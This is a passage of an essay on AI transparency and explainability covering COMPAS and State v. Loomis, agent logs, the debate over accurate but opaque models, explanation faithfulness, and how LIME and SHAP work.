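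Disclosing more of the program could not have fixed this, because the reasons for the rules were never in it. The physicians and programmers who wrote the rules had those reasons in their heads. A log of each rule's author and date would have done little more than identify whom a student could ask.

William Swartout designed XPLAIN (1983) to record the reasons for a program's steps as the program was written. An earlier program that advised on the heart drug digitalis could describe its steps but not justify them, because its programmers had used their medical knowledge to write the code without including that knowledge in it. For XPLAIN, Swartout supplied medical facts and general principles of treatment separately. An automatic program-writer combined them, step by step, into a working adviser and saved the derivation. When a physician asked why the serum calcium level was needed, XPLAIN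 could therefore give its current goal and also explain that high calcium, like digitalis, makes the heart more excitable, which can bring on a lethal rhythm.

This is still a good standard for rules that people write, such as a hospital's rule about second opinions or a lender's cut-off score. It works poorly for learned models because nobody derived their parameters from medical facts, so there is no derivation to save.

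### A language model that anyone can download

In July 2024 Meta released the weights of Llama 3.1, a language model whose largest version has 405 billion parameters. The model's internals, at least, are therefore not secret. Anyone with enough hardware can run the model, stop it partway through generating a word and read any number inside it.

A person who looked at one of the model's parameters every second, without stopping, would need nearly 13,000 years to see them all. Producing a single word, or piece of a word, takes about 800 billion arithmetic operations, so the model isn't simulatable. It isn't decomposable either, because a typical parameter has no meaning that can be stated in isolation. If a loan officer asks the model to assess an application and it recommends refusal, the officer can't find the reason even though the complete calculation is available.

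Also opening the training process provides only limited help in explaining a model's answers. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the training data and code for its OLMo models along with the weights. Its tool OLMoTrace finds passages in the data that match an answer word for word, which helps users check where a phrase might have come from. The developers warn users not to treat a match as the cause of the answer.

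Researchers can now partly explain how a model reaches some of its answers. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) traces intermediate steps in one of Anthropic's own models, such as identifying a state before naming its capital. The paper reports satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts tried, and such partial accounts have to pass faithfulness tests before anyone relies on them. This is progress, but it is still far from giving a loan officer a usable explanation of any given answer within hours.

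Open weights let a reviewer keep an exact copy of the model, run the same application through it again, change the applicant's age and compare the results. If a company serves the model from its own computers, she may not even be able to tell whether it is the same model as last month.

### State v. Loomis

In 2013, prosecutors in Wisconsin charged Eric Loomis in connection with a drive-by shooting. He denied involvement in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two lesser charges, fleeing a traffic officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. His sentencing report included results from COMPAS, a commercial tool that estimates the risk of reoffending, which rated him high risk on all three of its scales. The judge mentioned the results, ruled out probation and sentenced him to six years of confinement followed by five years of supervision.

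In *State v. Loomis* (2016), Loomis argued that the sentencing court's use of his COMPAS risk score violated his right to due process, partly because he couldn't challenge the score's accuracy without knowing how it was calculated. Northpointe, the company behind COMPAS, treated the weights as a trade secret. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected his appeal. It reasoned that the score was based on public records and his own answers to a questionnaire, which he could check for mistakes.

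He could check the inputs but not what happened to them. Loomis could have found a wrong conviction entered by a clerk, but not an absurd weight that Northpointe had given to a correct one. The parties couldn't even agree on how COMPAS took account of his sex. Justice Shirley Abrahamson wrote separately that the court had repeatedly asked both sides how the tool worked and that few answers were available.

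The model may not have been complicated. Northpointe's *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2015) describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of five items, including age, age at first arrest and history of violence, but omits the weights. On that description, a clerk who had the weights could have calculated the score by hand. In Burrell's terms, the opacity came from secrecy and hardly at all from scale, so a court could have ended it by ordering Northpointe to disclose the weights.

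The court's own conditions suggest that publishing the weights would not have solved the problem. It required future sentencing reports that include COMPAS scores to carry five warnings, and only one concerns the secrecy of the weights. The others are that the scores describe groups and can't pick out a particular high-risk individual, that some studies had raised questions about whether the tool rates minority offenders too high, that nobody had validated it on Wisconsin's population, and that its makers had not designed it for sentencing. Studying the formula would not reveal any of this, because these are facts about where the data came from, who tested the tool and what it was for. A defence expert had similarly complained that the judge didn't know what population COMPAS had compared Loomis with.

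The court also held that a score may not determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long. The sentencing judge had said that he would have imposed the same sentence without COMPAS. That is a claim about the process, and no one can confirm it from the model's weights or the transcript. He may have been right, but he said this after seeing the score, at a hearing on whether its use had been proper.

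### An agent that records everything

An AI agent, in the current sense, is a system that uses a language model to carry out a task over many steps, with tools such as search, email and databases. Software can easily record every message, query and file the agent handles, so the process looks more open than that of any human office.

Suppose a council sets an agent to work overnight on 400 suspected overpayments of housing support. For each case, the agent reads the file, queries two databases, drafts a letter and recommends whether to reclaim the money. At 5,000 words a case, the log would be two million words long. A reviewer reading 250 words a minute would need about 133 hours, or more than three working weeks, to read the night's log, and the council would have another one by the following evening.

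Creel makes the same point about computer-aided proofs. Someone could in principle print and check every step, and each step might be perfectly clear, but for some programs reading them all would take longer than a human lifetime. The reader also has to understand how the steps combine. For example, the line "address retrieved from contractor's database" doesn't show that the address is four years old or that the next thirty steps depend on it.

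A long log is still useful to someone who knows what to look for. When a tenant complains that a letter concerned the wrong flat, an official can search for her case and probably find the old address within minutes. The log is much less useful to someone who has to find out whether anything went wrong at all. For that, the council could sample cases at random, require the agent to record which facts each recommendation rests on, or require it to get approval before reclaiming money. The council could also ask another language model to summarize the log, but somebody would then have to check the summary against the log.

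Even a perfect log of an agent's actions does not show the model's internals. The log may include reasoning that the agent wrote in plain English, but faithfulness tests are again needed to check whether that text matches what actually produced the action.

According to Legal 500's *AI Agents And UK Data Protection Law* (2026), the ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, opened a call for evidence on these systems in October 2026. It questioned whether one general explanation before an agent starts is enough, since the agent's sources and the recipients of the data can change on every run. The ICO thinks the friction caused by notifications and approval steps during a run may be necessary. It also suggests that organisations register each agent to an owner, with a set purpose and permissions. None of these measures would shorten the log, but registration would tell the tenant whom to contact.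 Malcolm (2026), in *Developers creating agentic AI services for consumers*, expects the resulting guidance in spring 2027.

### Which openness answers whose question

Greif, in *Models, Algorithms, and the Subjects of Transparency*, asks whether transparency is a property of an AI system or of the situation of the person trying to understand it. Transparency as access can often be treated as a property of the system, since a file is either public or it isn't. But transparency as understanding only makes sense as a property of the person's situation, because the same model weights can answer a designer's question and be useless to a patient.

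Designers need both kinds of openness. They can use the internals to locate a fault in the computation, and knowledge of the process to find out whether the fault began earlier, as with the arrest records. If the biopsy model scores healthy tissue too high, the cause may be a parameter, or one hospital with an unusual scanner may have supplied most of the cancer cases in the training data.

When the doctor asks why this patient got this score, she is asking about a rather small part of the model's internals, the path from the scan to the score. She has no use for the weights as such. To decide whether to act on the score, she needs to know about the process: whether the scan was the right one, whether anyone has tested the model on patients like hers, and how often it was wrong.

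The kind of openness an affected person needs depends on what decided the case. Openness about the process is enough for a patient whose doctor can point to a shadow on the scan. An applicant also needs some account of how the model treated her data if an official merely confirmed its score. Both need to know about the process, if only to learn whether a person's judgment or the model's output decided their case.

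Reviewers rely mainly on information about the process. A hospital board, for example, wants to know who saw the model's score, who overrode it and whether the rules allowed that. Some questions are about the model itself, such as whether it treats women differently from men with the same record. Reviewers can often answer that by running test cases, without reading the model's parameters, if they have access to the model and enough data. People are also still responsible for how they use an opaque model. Whoever chose it for this use can say what it was supposed to do and what evidence there was that it could.

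### What publishing everything leaves out

If an organisation published its model's weights, code and training data, the inputs to each case, the minutes of every meeting and a complete log, a person affected by a decision would still have to find the few lines that concern her. Most of the work of explaining is selecting what is relevant, and publishing everything leaves that work to the person with the least time and training to do it.

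Ananny and Crawford's *Seeing without knowing* criticises the assumption that seeing a system amounts to knowing how it works and being able to govern it. One of the ten limitations of transparency it lists is that disclosure can be used to hide information. An organisation can bury an awkward fact in an enormous release and truthfully say that it withheld nothing. The ICO's 2026 draft guidance on automated decisions takes a modest step against this by telling organisations to avoid "overly-technical or complex explanations of algorithms or how code works", as Inside Privacy's *UK ICO consults on draft automated decision making guidance and sets expectations* reports. The EU's top court has likewise ruled, in a case on credit scoring, that handing over a complex formula does not explain a decision.

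Publication also can't supply what nobody wrote down, so it matters a great deal what people record at the time. MYCIN's reasons were missing from the program, and the transcript of Loomis's sentencing includes only the part of the judge's thinking that he chose to say aloud.

Openness about a model's internals also gives nobody the power to change a decision. With Northpointe's weights, Loomis could have recalculated his score and perhaps found a mistake. He would still have needed a court willing to hear the argument that the mistake had affected his sentence, when the sentencing judge had already said that the score had not affected it.

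## Whether an accurate but opaque model is enough

Explaining decisions takes work, and it can mean giving up a more accurate model for one that people can follow. Several philosophers doubt this is worthwhile. They argue that doctors and officials may use a model in high-stakes decisions if it has proved accurate enough, even if nobody can explain its outputs. Their case has four premises.

1. **Outcomes matter most.** A way of making decisions is acceptable if it gets the right result often enough. Buijsman finds this assumption behind all arguments of this kind, although nobody who makes them says so outright. He compares it to John Rawls's idea of imperfect procedural justice, on which criminal trials are just if they convict the guilty and free the innocent often enough.
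2. **A reliable model gives better outcomes.** According to Durán and Jongsma (2021), in *Who is afraid of black box algorithms?*, a doctor may believe a model's result, such as a dose of chemotherapy, because a reliable process produced it. They call this view computational reliabilism.
3. **Explanations cost accuracy.** If the most accurate models are also the hardest to follow, insisting on one that people can follow means accepting more mistakes. The philosopher Alex John London argued in 2019 that in medicine these mistakes are missed diagnoses and needless tests. He called a blanket preference for simpler models a "lethal prejudice".
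4. **People can't explain their own judgements either.** London points out that doctors prescribed aspirin for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and that they often judge how a treatment will suit a particular patient in ways they can't spell out.

If all four are true, a patient who insists on an explanation is asking for worse care.

London's best evidence comes from cases in which doctors had a convincing explanation that was wrong. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy to less drastic operations for breast cancer because their theory of the disease implied that removing more tissue would stop the cancer from coming back. Clinical trials eventually showed that the theory was false. This is a strong argument for testing treatments even when doctors can explain them, but it doesn't show that explanations are useless once the testing is done.

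### Three problems that explanations are supposed to solve

Maya Krishnan (2020) considers three reasons people give for wanting explanations and tries to address each without relying on explanations. Buijsman summarises her replies.

One argument for requiring explainability is that decision-makers need an explanation to be justified in relying on an output. Krishnan replies, much as Durán and Jongsma do, that a sufficiently reliable process is enough to justify relying on it.

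People also want explanations so that they can detect discrimination. Krishnan answers that they can compare a model's results across groups, and correct unfair differences with techniques that don't require anyone to understand the model. Comparing results works well for finding a difference, but less well for deciding whether it is unfair. Babic, Cohen and Savulescu (2026), in *Justifiability and AI*, imagine a hospital that treats the sickest flu patients first and refuses Black patients four times as often as White ones. Perhaps the White patients really are sicker, or perhaps the hospital's measure of sickness misses more illness in Black patients. The refusal rates would be the same either way. To find out why the difference arose, the hospital would have to examine patients, but not necessarily look inside a model.

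The remaining problem is how to combine a person's judgement with a model's output when the two conflict. Krishnan suggests that knowing which features the model used is enough. Buijsman doubts this, because people in experiments did little better when they saw how important each feature was to the output. But a list of inputs is different from importance scores, and it can be useful. If a doctor knows that the biopsy model never received her patient's family history, which includes several cases of breast cancer, she has good reason to think its estimate is too low. But the list won't help her if her judgement differs from the model's estimate when both are based on the same scan.

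### What a model is reliable at

Durán and Jongsma's standard for a reliable model, as Buijsman explains it, covers how people specified, coded, used and maintained the model, as well as how it scored on tests. It also requires expert knowledge to support the connection between the inputs and the decision. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces might do well on a test, but it would still fail this standard, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to criminality. The stricter standard is sensible, but experts can apply it only if they know what the model uses, so it requires some of the openness that reliability was supposed to make unnecessary.

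London discusses a case that shows why the test score alone is not enough. Rich Caruana and colleagues worked with models that predicted a pneumonia patient's risk of death. The most accurate, a neural network, gave patients with asthma a lower risk than others because hospitals usually sent them straight to intensive care, where the extra treatment saved many of them. The prediction was accurate for patients who received that treatment, but a hospital that used it to decide who could safely go home would have sent away people who badly needed care. Caruana and his colleagues preferred a less accurate model in which they could see and change the weight on asthma.

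The neural network reliably predicted what happened to patients under existing care, but the hospital needed to know what would happen to them without that care. Testing the network on old records could not have revealed the problem, because the asthmatic patients in those records had received the extra care. Someone who knew the hospital's admission practice might have spotted the problem without seeing the model's internals, if they had thought to ask about asthma.

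Durán and Jongsma also claim less than the full argument requires. They accept that ethical concerns remain even when a model's results are trustworthy, and that a justified belief in a result is necessary but not sufficient for a physician to act on it. Véliz, Prunkl and colleagues (2021), in *We might be afraid of black-box algorithms*, likewise stress that a justified belief does not by itself justify an action. A doctor may be justified in believing that a lump has a ten per cent chance of being malignant, but whether she should take a sample also depends on the risks of the procedure and on what the patient wants.

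### An experiment with 181 recruiters

Buijsman's main reply is that an accurate model doesn't guarantee an accurate decision. In high-stakes settings a person usually decides, so an accurate model helps only if that person follows it when it is right and not when it is wrong. One of his main examples is the experiment in which recruiters with a more accurate tool seemed to do worse.

In *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, Dell'Acqua asked recruiters to review applications for a software job and pick out everyone whose mathematical ability was above a certain level. He built the applications from an international survey that had tested people's maths, so he knew the right answers. Some recruiters worked alone. The others received recommendations from a tool that was right about 75%, about 85% or almost 100% of the time, and he told them how accurate their tool was. Everyone practised on twelve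 applications with feedback before assessing the 32 that counted.

He had predicted that a better tool could produce worse decisions, using a mathematical model of a recruiter's effort. The recruiter can accept the tool's recommendation without effort, or spend effort *C* and be certain of the right answer. After seeing the recommendation, she believes the applicant is good with probability *P*. If she makes no effort, her chance of being right is the larger of *P* and 1 − *P*, so effort is worthwhile only when *P* lies between *C* and 1 − *C*. Suppose *C* is 0.2. A vague tool might leave her at *P* = 0.6, so she checks the application and gets it right. A better tool might take her to *P* = 0.9, so she accepts the recommendation and is wrong one time in ten. Her mistakes happen with tools between useless and perfect, because she always checks when the tool is useless and never needs to when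 it is perfect.

The following results combine Dell'Acqua's average for recruiters who worked alone with his estimates of each tool's effect, adjusted for the recruiters' characteristics.

| Recruiter's aid | Correct decisions | Score weighted by confidence (1 to 10) | Seconds per application |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 72.3% | 7.08 | 20 |
| Tool right 75% of the time | 75.4% | 7.37 | 30 |
| Tool right 85% of the time | 74.4% | 7.16 | 19 |
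| Tool right almost always | 84.8% | 7.84 | 19 |

This experiment is weak evidence that better AI makes workers worse, though people often retell it as proof. The share of correct decisions differed by only one percentage point between the two imperfect tools, which could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.52). The gap is clearer on the score that rewards confident right answers and penalises confident wrong ones, but still borderline (*p* = 0.05 or 0.06, depending on the analysis). Recruiters with the better tool spent much less time on each application. Buijsman reports that they also clicked less, but that difference was not statistically significant. These results exclude 19 recruiters who failed an attention check.

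The wording of Dell'Acqua's instructions may also have affected the results. Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, notes that the instructions described the better tool as performing "very well" with "a few mistakes", and the worse one as performing "well" with "some mistakes". Recruiters may have reacted to those words rather than to the percentages. Collins doubts that the difference in accuracy would replicate, though he is more optimistic about the difference in time.

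The table nevertheless supports Buijsman's basic point. Making the tool ten percentage points more accurate did not measurably improve the recruiters' decisions. On its own, the better tool would have been right about 85% of the time, but the recruiters who used it were right only 74% of the time. Even those with the almost perfect tool overruled it often enough to be wrong in about 15% of cases.

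Collins concludes from these figures that recruiters should be taken out of simple prediction tasks altogether, which defenders of opaque models would welcome. The experiment doesn't rule this out, but it also can't show that explanations would have helped, because none of the recruiters received any. The theory behind the experiment assumes that a recruiter who makes an effort always finds the right answer. Recruiters working alone were wrong more than a quarter of the time, so checking the tool's advice was worth much less to them than the theory implies.

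Buijsman offers another argument based on outcomes, which is that explanations help people correct a decision process over time. When Tesla's software mistook the full moon for an orange traffic light, the colour and shape made the cause easy to guess. Subtler mistakes are harder to diagnose, and without a diagnosis an organisation may repeat them. But he admits that even developers who know why a neural network failed can often do little more than retrain it on different data.

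Buijsman's argument also depends on explanations that mostly don't exist yet. In many experiments, the usual kinds of explanation have done little to improve people's decisions. Buijsman thinks this is because those methods don't give people any real understanding of the model, and he notes that the same people were no better at predicting its outputs. He may be right, but then most of the evidence so far can't show whether real understanding would improve decisions.

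### What an interpretable model costs

A post-hoc explanation doesn't make a model less accurate, because it doesn't change the model. London's worry about accuracy applies when someone replaces an opaque model with an interpretable one.

In a 2019 paper, the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin argued that people should stop explaining black-box models for high-stakes decisions and use interpretable ones instead. She finds that simple models often predict about as well as complicated ones when the data are a table of meaningful facts, such as a criminal or credit record. One of her examples is COMPAS, the secret risk score in the Loomis case. On records from a Florida county, a short list of rules about age, sex and earlier offences predicted rearrest about as accurately as COMPAS did. If the same was true in Wisconsin, the secrecy that Loomis complained about did not give the court more accurate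 predictions.

Statistical theory helps explain this. Dziugaite, Ben-David and Roy (2020) treat interpretability as a restriction on the set of models from which a learning algorithm may choose. The best model in the restricted set can't be more accurate than the best in the full set. But the algorithm learns from a limited number of past cases, so it may not find the best model in either set. With more models to choose from, it is also more likely to choose one that fits chance patterns in those cases and does badly on new ones. An interpretable model can therefore match or beat an opaque one when data are scarce or the underlying pattern is simple. When the pattern is complicated and data are plentiful, the restriction may reduce accuracy.

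Buijsman cites several studies, on subjects including public policy and fraud detection, that found no clear trade-off between accuracy and explainability. In one of them, Andrew Bell and colleagues (2022) tested how well people understood different models in two areas of public policy. They found no direct trade-off, partly because people did not always understand the supposedly interpretable models any better than the opaque ones, which is awkward for Rudin as well. More information about a model sometimes seemed to confuse people.

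An organisation that uses an opaque model may not have needed one. The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Explanation and justification in partial view AI models*, an account of a 2022 panel, reports three reasons the computer scientist Finale Doshi-Velez gave for using such models. Complex models can be more accurate for images and sound, and large systems may combine many models that are hard to untangle. Developers also find it easier to train an opaque model and offer a partial view of it afterwards, which saves them work whether or not the model is more accurate.

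The trade-off is most plausible for the kinds of data that interest London. Babic and colleagues support interpretable models where people can build them, but warn that for images, text or genetic data, an equally good simple model may be very hard to find or may not exist. A lender with a table of twenty facts about each applicant should therefore have to show that its opaque model is better than a good scorecard. A hospital that reads scans has a stronger case for an opaque model, but it should still measure how much accuracy it would lose with a simpler one.

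A loss of accuracy may be worth accepting if doctors use the simpler model better. Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2022), in *The virtues of interpretable medical AI*, argue that the benefits of medical AI depend on how doctors and patients interpret its outputs, and that preferring an accurate black box could itself be a lethal prejudice. The recruiter example shows that accuracy can be lost between a model's output and the final decision, but experiments have to test whether an interpretable model would prevent that loss.

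### Whether people meet the standard themselves

John Zerilli and colleagues (2019) ask whether demanding more transparency from algorithms than from people is a double standard. They review evidence that people often have poor access to the causes of their own decisions. When people explain a decision, they cite their beliefs and desires, and nobody expects a judge to describe her brain activity. Zerilli and colleagues therefore argue that explanations of algorithms should also be at the level of reasons, and that regulators who demand a model's inner workings may be asking for more than is useful.

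This supports opaque models less than London's premise might suggest. If models and people were held to the same standard, a bank would not have to describe each parameter of its model, but it would still have to give the kind of reasons people expect from a loan officer.

Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2022) defend a double standard, arguing that in some situations people should demand more transparency from algorithms than from humans. Automated transport is an important example. There is good reason to demand more of machines. When a driver says he braked because he saw a child, other people can understand this because they see and think in roughly the same way. A car's software may have reacted to a pattern that no person would notice, so describing what it "saw" could be badly misleading.

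Jocelyn Maclure (2021) objects that comparing one human mind with one neural network leaves out institutions. A judge, for example, works with published laws, opposing lawyers, written reasons and a court of appeal. These arrangements exist partly because individual minds are unreliable. Buijsman similarly argues that other people can assess a human explanation even when it is imperfect. If a doctor gives a bad reason for a biopsy, her colleagues can dispute it.

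London fairly replies that people can measure and improve a model's accuracy much more easily than a doctor's. They can run ten thousand old scans through a model in an afternoon, and hospitals should use this advantage. But knowing that a model is usually right doesn't tell a doctor whether it is right about a particular patient. When a doctor's judgement is in doubt, her colleagues can ask her about the case, but they can't question an opaque model's reasoning in the same way.

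### Arguments that don't depend on outcomes

Suppose two banks use the same model and make identical decisions about who gets a loan, but only one tells refused applicants why. If accuracy is all that matters, the banks are equally good.

Kate Vredenburgh (2022) disagrees. She bases a right to explanation on what she calls informed self-advocacy, people's ability to represent their own interests when an institution makes decisions about them. According to Buijsman, this includes planning ahead within a system of rules and holding someone to account afterwards for mistakes or unfairness. An applicant who learns that late payments count against her can pay on time next year, while the silent bank's applicant has to guess what to change. Part of the benefit is a better outcome for her later, but the argument doesn't rely on that. People's ability to influence what happens to them matters even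 when someone else could have arranged the same result.

Seth Lazar (2024) argues that AI systems create and strengthen power over people, and that in a democracy anyone who exercises such power needs proper authority and must use fair procedures. Explanations are one check on that power. Lazar would object even to a system that always served the common good if the people under its power had no say over it, much as someone might object to a wise and kind dictator.

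These arguments support explanation, but they don't establish how much of it people need. Buijsman describes proposals, including an earlier one of his own, under which an organisation would publish what its system is for, what the system optimises, how well it performs, how it is biased and whether human oversight works. Citizens could use this information to oppose a system without knowing anything about its internals. But Buijsman now thinks it isn't enough, because an applicant could challenge the bank's whole system and still be unable to challenge her own refusal.

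The argument from self-advocacy is more persuasive for loans, benefits and prison sentences than for diagnosis. A person can change her behaviour to qualify for a loan, but planning ahead won't change whether the lump on her scan is malignant. She may reasonably prefer a more accurate diagnosis to a better-explained one. But she still has to consent to the biopsy, and Berman Chan (2023) argues that doctors who respect patients' dignity and autonomy must be able to explain a diagnosis or recommendation.

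### Justification instead of explanation

Babic and colleagues agree that people are often owed reasons, but think explanations of a model provide the wrong kind. They distinguish motivating reasons, which move someone to act, from normative reasons, which count in favour of the action. In their example, John gives blood because he suspects he has an infectious disease and knows the blood service will test him for it. This explains his action but doesn't justify it, because he could have asked his doctor for a test without putting anyone else at risk.

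The same distinction applies to a patient called Tom, who learns that an algorithm has put him low in the queue for a kidney. Babic and colleagues would tell him how the queue weighs need, the chance of a successful transplant and expected years of life, and argue that this is a fair way to share out scarce kidneys. They would not answer him with a list of the inputs that lowered his score. On their view, an algorithm is justifiable if there is an acceptable ethical case for how its use distributes benefits and harms, and if it is also reliable, people can trust it without understanding it.

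They conclude that explainability is neither necessary nor sufficient. They show that it isn't sufficient by imagining a perfectly transparent organ allocation algorithm that penalises patients who drive red sports cars. Nobody should accept that rule, even though everyone could understand it. Their example of why explainability isn't necessary is paracetamol, which people reasonably trust because of trials and regulators, although scientists still don't fully know how it works.

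The sports car example succeeds, but it also creates a difficulty for their other claim. If the algorithm were opaque, someone would have to discover the penalty before anyone could object to it. Averages for age, race and survival might look fair, and no one would think to check the results by type of car. Babic and colleagues say that a patient's race should never enter the calculation, but a hospital can't promise this without knowing something about what the algorithm uses. Justifying an allocation may not require explaining every parameter, but it does require some true information about how the allocation was made.

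Their comparison with courts has a similar limit. An appeals judge, they say, assesses the reasons in a trial judge's written opinion and doesn't try to discover what actually led to her decision. They acknowledge an exception if she took a bribe. But bribery matters because the actual cause of a decision can make good written reasons worthless. The trial judge has also signed her reasons, whereas an opaque model gives none, so someone else has to supply them afterwards. A letter that justifies refusing housing support on grounds the caseworker never considered would have the same fault.

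Babic and colleagues also criticise post-hoc explanations as rationalisations that only approximate a model. *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations of Medical AI* replies that approximations can still improve a doctor's working understanding of a model and help her justify decisions she has made with it. If so, explanation and justification are less separate than Babic and colleagues suggest.

### What each side has established

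Defenders of opaque models have shown that explanations can't replace testing and that requiring interpretable models everywhere could harm patients, but they haven't shown that accuracy is enough. A model may accurately answer the wrong question, as in the asthma and pneumonia case, and people may use a good model badly.

Critics of the view that accuracy is enough have shown that people can have a claim to reasons even when the outcome is right, and that an organisation often needs to know why a result occurred in order to defend it. Their case that explanations improve outcomes is weaker, since poor results with an opaque model could also be a reason to change or remove the person's role.

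How much explanation a decision needs therefore depends a lot on the model's role in it. Reviewing the medical debate, Blackman similarly finds a compelling case against opaque systems that act autonomously, but not against all medical AI that lacks explainability. An accurate opaque model may well be enough to choose which scans a radiologist reads first, as long as she reads them all in time. But if a bank uses one to refuse loans, an applicant can't learn from the model's accuracy what she could do differently or whether the bank has made a mistake about her.

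## Whether an explanation is true of the model

An explanation can help a refused applicant find a mistake only if it describes what the model actually did, and she can't tell whether it does from how convincing it sounds. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) distinguishes plausibility, which is how convincing an explanation is to people, from faithfulness, which is how accurately it reflects the process that produced the model's output. Researchers had often conflated the two.

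A program trained on human-written explanations will learn to write convincing ones, but nothing in that training connects its explanations to the model they are supposed to explain. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, with an explanation that she takes to be the model's reasoning. They think a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst case, because her decision has legal consequences and would rest on reasons the model never used.

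Asking people whether an explanation looks right measures only its plausibility, because they don't already know how the model works. An article in Communications of the ACM describes a heat map for a chest X-ray that a model had classified as pneumonia. The highlighted area covered much of one quadrant of a lung, so a doctor couldn't tell whether the model had used a cloudy patch in the lung, the outline of the heart, or a texture produced by the X-ray machine. People tend to assume that the model used whatever they would have used.

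Better decisions by users don't prove that an explanation is faithful to the model either. Jacovi and Goldberg describe a fictional system that highlights random meaningful words when the model is right and random punctuation when it is wrong. Users would learn to distrust the model when they saw highlighted punctuation, and they would make fewer mistakes, even though the highlighted text had played no part in producing the model's output.

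Testing whether an explanation is faithful to the model means experimenting on the model. If a heat map marks the edge of a lump as the most important area, researchers can blot out the edge and check whether the model's score changes, then blot out an area marked as unimportant and check whether the score stays the same. Jacovi and Goldberg want the same tests for models that developers call inherently interpretable. Many researchers treated attention weights, which control how much a neural network draws on each word, as a built-in explanation until experiments cast doubt on that view.

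### How LIME explains one case

A complicated model may behave quite simply on cases similar to the one being explained. Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, used this idea to design LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations), which fits a simple model to the complicated model's behaviour on those similar cases.

1. Divide the scan into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
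2. Make many altered copies of the scan, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. Run the original model on every copy and record the scores.
4. Give each copy a weight that depends on how similar it is to the original scan. The formula is π(z) = exp(−D(x, z)² / σ²), where D is the distance between the scan x and the copy z, and σ controls how quickly the weight falls with distance.
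5. Fit a linear model that predicts the scores from which patches are visible, using no more than a fixed number of patches.

The fitting step finds the linear model *g* with the smallest weighted error, Σ π(z) (f(z) − g(z′))². Here f(z) is the original model's score for a copy, and z′ lists the patches visible in it. The explanation is the set of positive or negative weights that *g* gives the chosen patches. In 2016, producing an explanation took under three seconds on a laptop for one kind of model and about ten minutes for an image network.

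LIME can expose serious faults in a model. Ribeiro and colleagues applied it to a model that sorted messages from online discussion groups into those about Christianity and those about atheism. The model correctly classified 94% of the messages kept back for testing, but LIME showed that it relied on words from the message headers, such as "Posting" and "Host". The training data confirmed the problem, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the messages and 99% of those were in the atheism group. The researchers could therefore check the explanation against the data and did not have to rely on its plausibility alone.

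LIME can't find a reason that its alterations don't test. If a model classifies photographs as old because they have a brown tint, greying out patches won't reveal this, since the tint is everywhere. LIME's linear model may also fit badly if the original model's behaviour is complicated even for inputs close to the case being explained. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model reproduced the original model's scores and showing this to the user, which would at least warn a doctor when the approximation is poor.

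A LIME explanation also varies with the random copies and with the definition of "similar". *Why Should You Trust My Explanation?* (2019) identifies the sampling of copies as one of several sources of uncertainty in LIME. Babic's objection that post-hoc explanations are rationalisations also applies to LIME. At the 2022 panel reported by the Schwartz Reisman Institute, he compared such explanations to a court clerk's claim that a judge denied parole because the prisoner was wearing an orange shirt. A rule about orange shirts might fit the judge's decisions without being her reason for them.

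### How SHAP divides an output

SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations) uses a method from game theory for dividing a joint payoff among the players who earned it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) applies this method by treating the model's inputs as the players and its output as the payoff. The calculation starts with nothing known about the case, so the expected output is the model's average output. It then reveals the inputs one at a time and records how much each one changes the expected output. That change can depend on which inputs were revealed earlier, so SHAP averages it over every possible order.

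The formula for the share of input *i* is

φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

where *n* is the number of inputs and the sum runs over every group *S* of inputs that doesn't contain *i*. The term v(S) is the output to expect when only the inputs in *S* are known, so the second bracket is the change that *i* makes when it joins them. The first bracket is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the inputs in *S* come before *i*. With twenty inputs there are over a million possible groups, so programs usually estimate the shares from a sample.

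Lundberg and Lee show that Shapley values are the only way of dividing the output that has three properties. First, the shares and the starting value add up exactly to the output. Second, an input that is missing from the case gets no share. Third, if a model changes so that an input contributes at least as much as before, whatever the other inputs are, that input's share doesn't fall. LIME's usual weights don't guarantee the first or third property, but Lundberg and Lee found other weights that make the same kind of fitting produce Shapley values.

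The uniqueness result for Shapley values applies only after someone has decided what it means not to know an input, so it does not by itself settle which explanation is correct. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019) point out in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation* that people have made this decision in many ways, with very different results. In their view, this makes the claim of uniqueness meaningless.

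Suppose a lender's model uses income but not postcode, and people in some postcodes earn much more than people in others. If SHAP fills in an unknown income with incomes typical of the applicant's postcode, learning the postcode changes the expected output, so SHAP attributes part of the prediction to postcode. If it instead fills in incomes from applicants anywhere, it attributes nothing to postcode. The first calculation would mislead a reviewer who wants to know whether the model uses postcode. But the second can create combinations that hardly exist, such as a student with a pensioner's work history, and the model's output for such a person may be a poor guide to how it treats real applicants.

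### One output, several correct explanations

How much an input contributed to a decision depends heavily on the comparison used. For example, a lender's model has two inputs, each 0 or 1. The first is 1 if the applicant earns enough, and the second is 1 if she has never missed a payment. The model outputs 1 (approve) only if both are 1. It approves an applicant with (1,1), and someone asks how much each input contributed.

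We can compare her with an applicant who has (0,0). The output stays at 0 until both income and the payment record have changed, so whichever changes second gets all the credit. Averaging over the two orders gives each feature 0.5.

If we now compare her with an applicant who has (1,0), income contributes 0 because their incomes are the same. The payment record contributes 1, which is the whole difference in output.

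| Reference case | Starting output | Income | Payment record | Question it answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0) | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | Why approve her and not someone who fails on both? |
| (1,0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | Why approve her and not someone who earns enough but has missed a payment? |
| Average of all four combinations, if equally common | 0.25 | 0.375 | 0.375 | Why is her output higher than average? |

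All three calculations are correct and faithful to the model. Their results differ because they measure different things. A display that shows only "income: 0.5" leaves out what was measured, so an applicant could easily read the number as a fixed fact about how the lender treats income.

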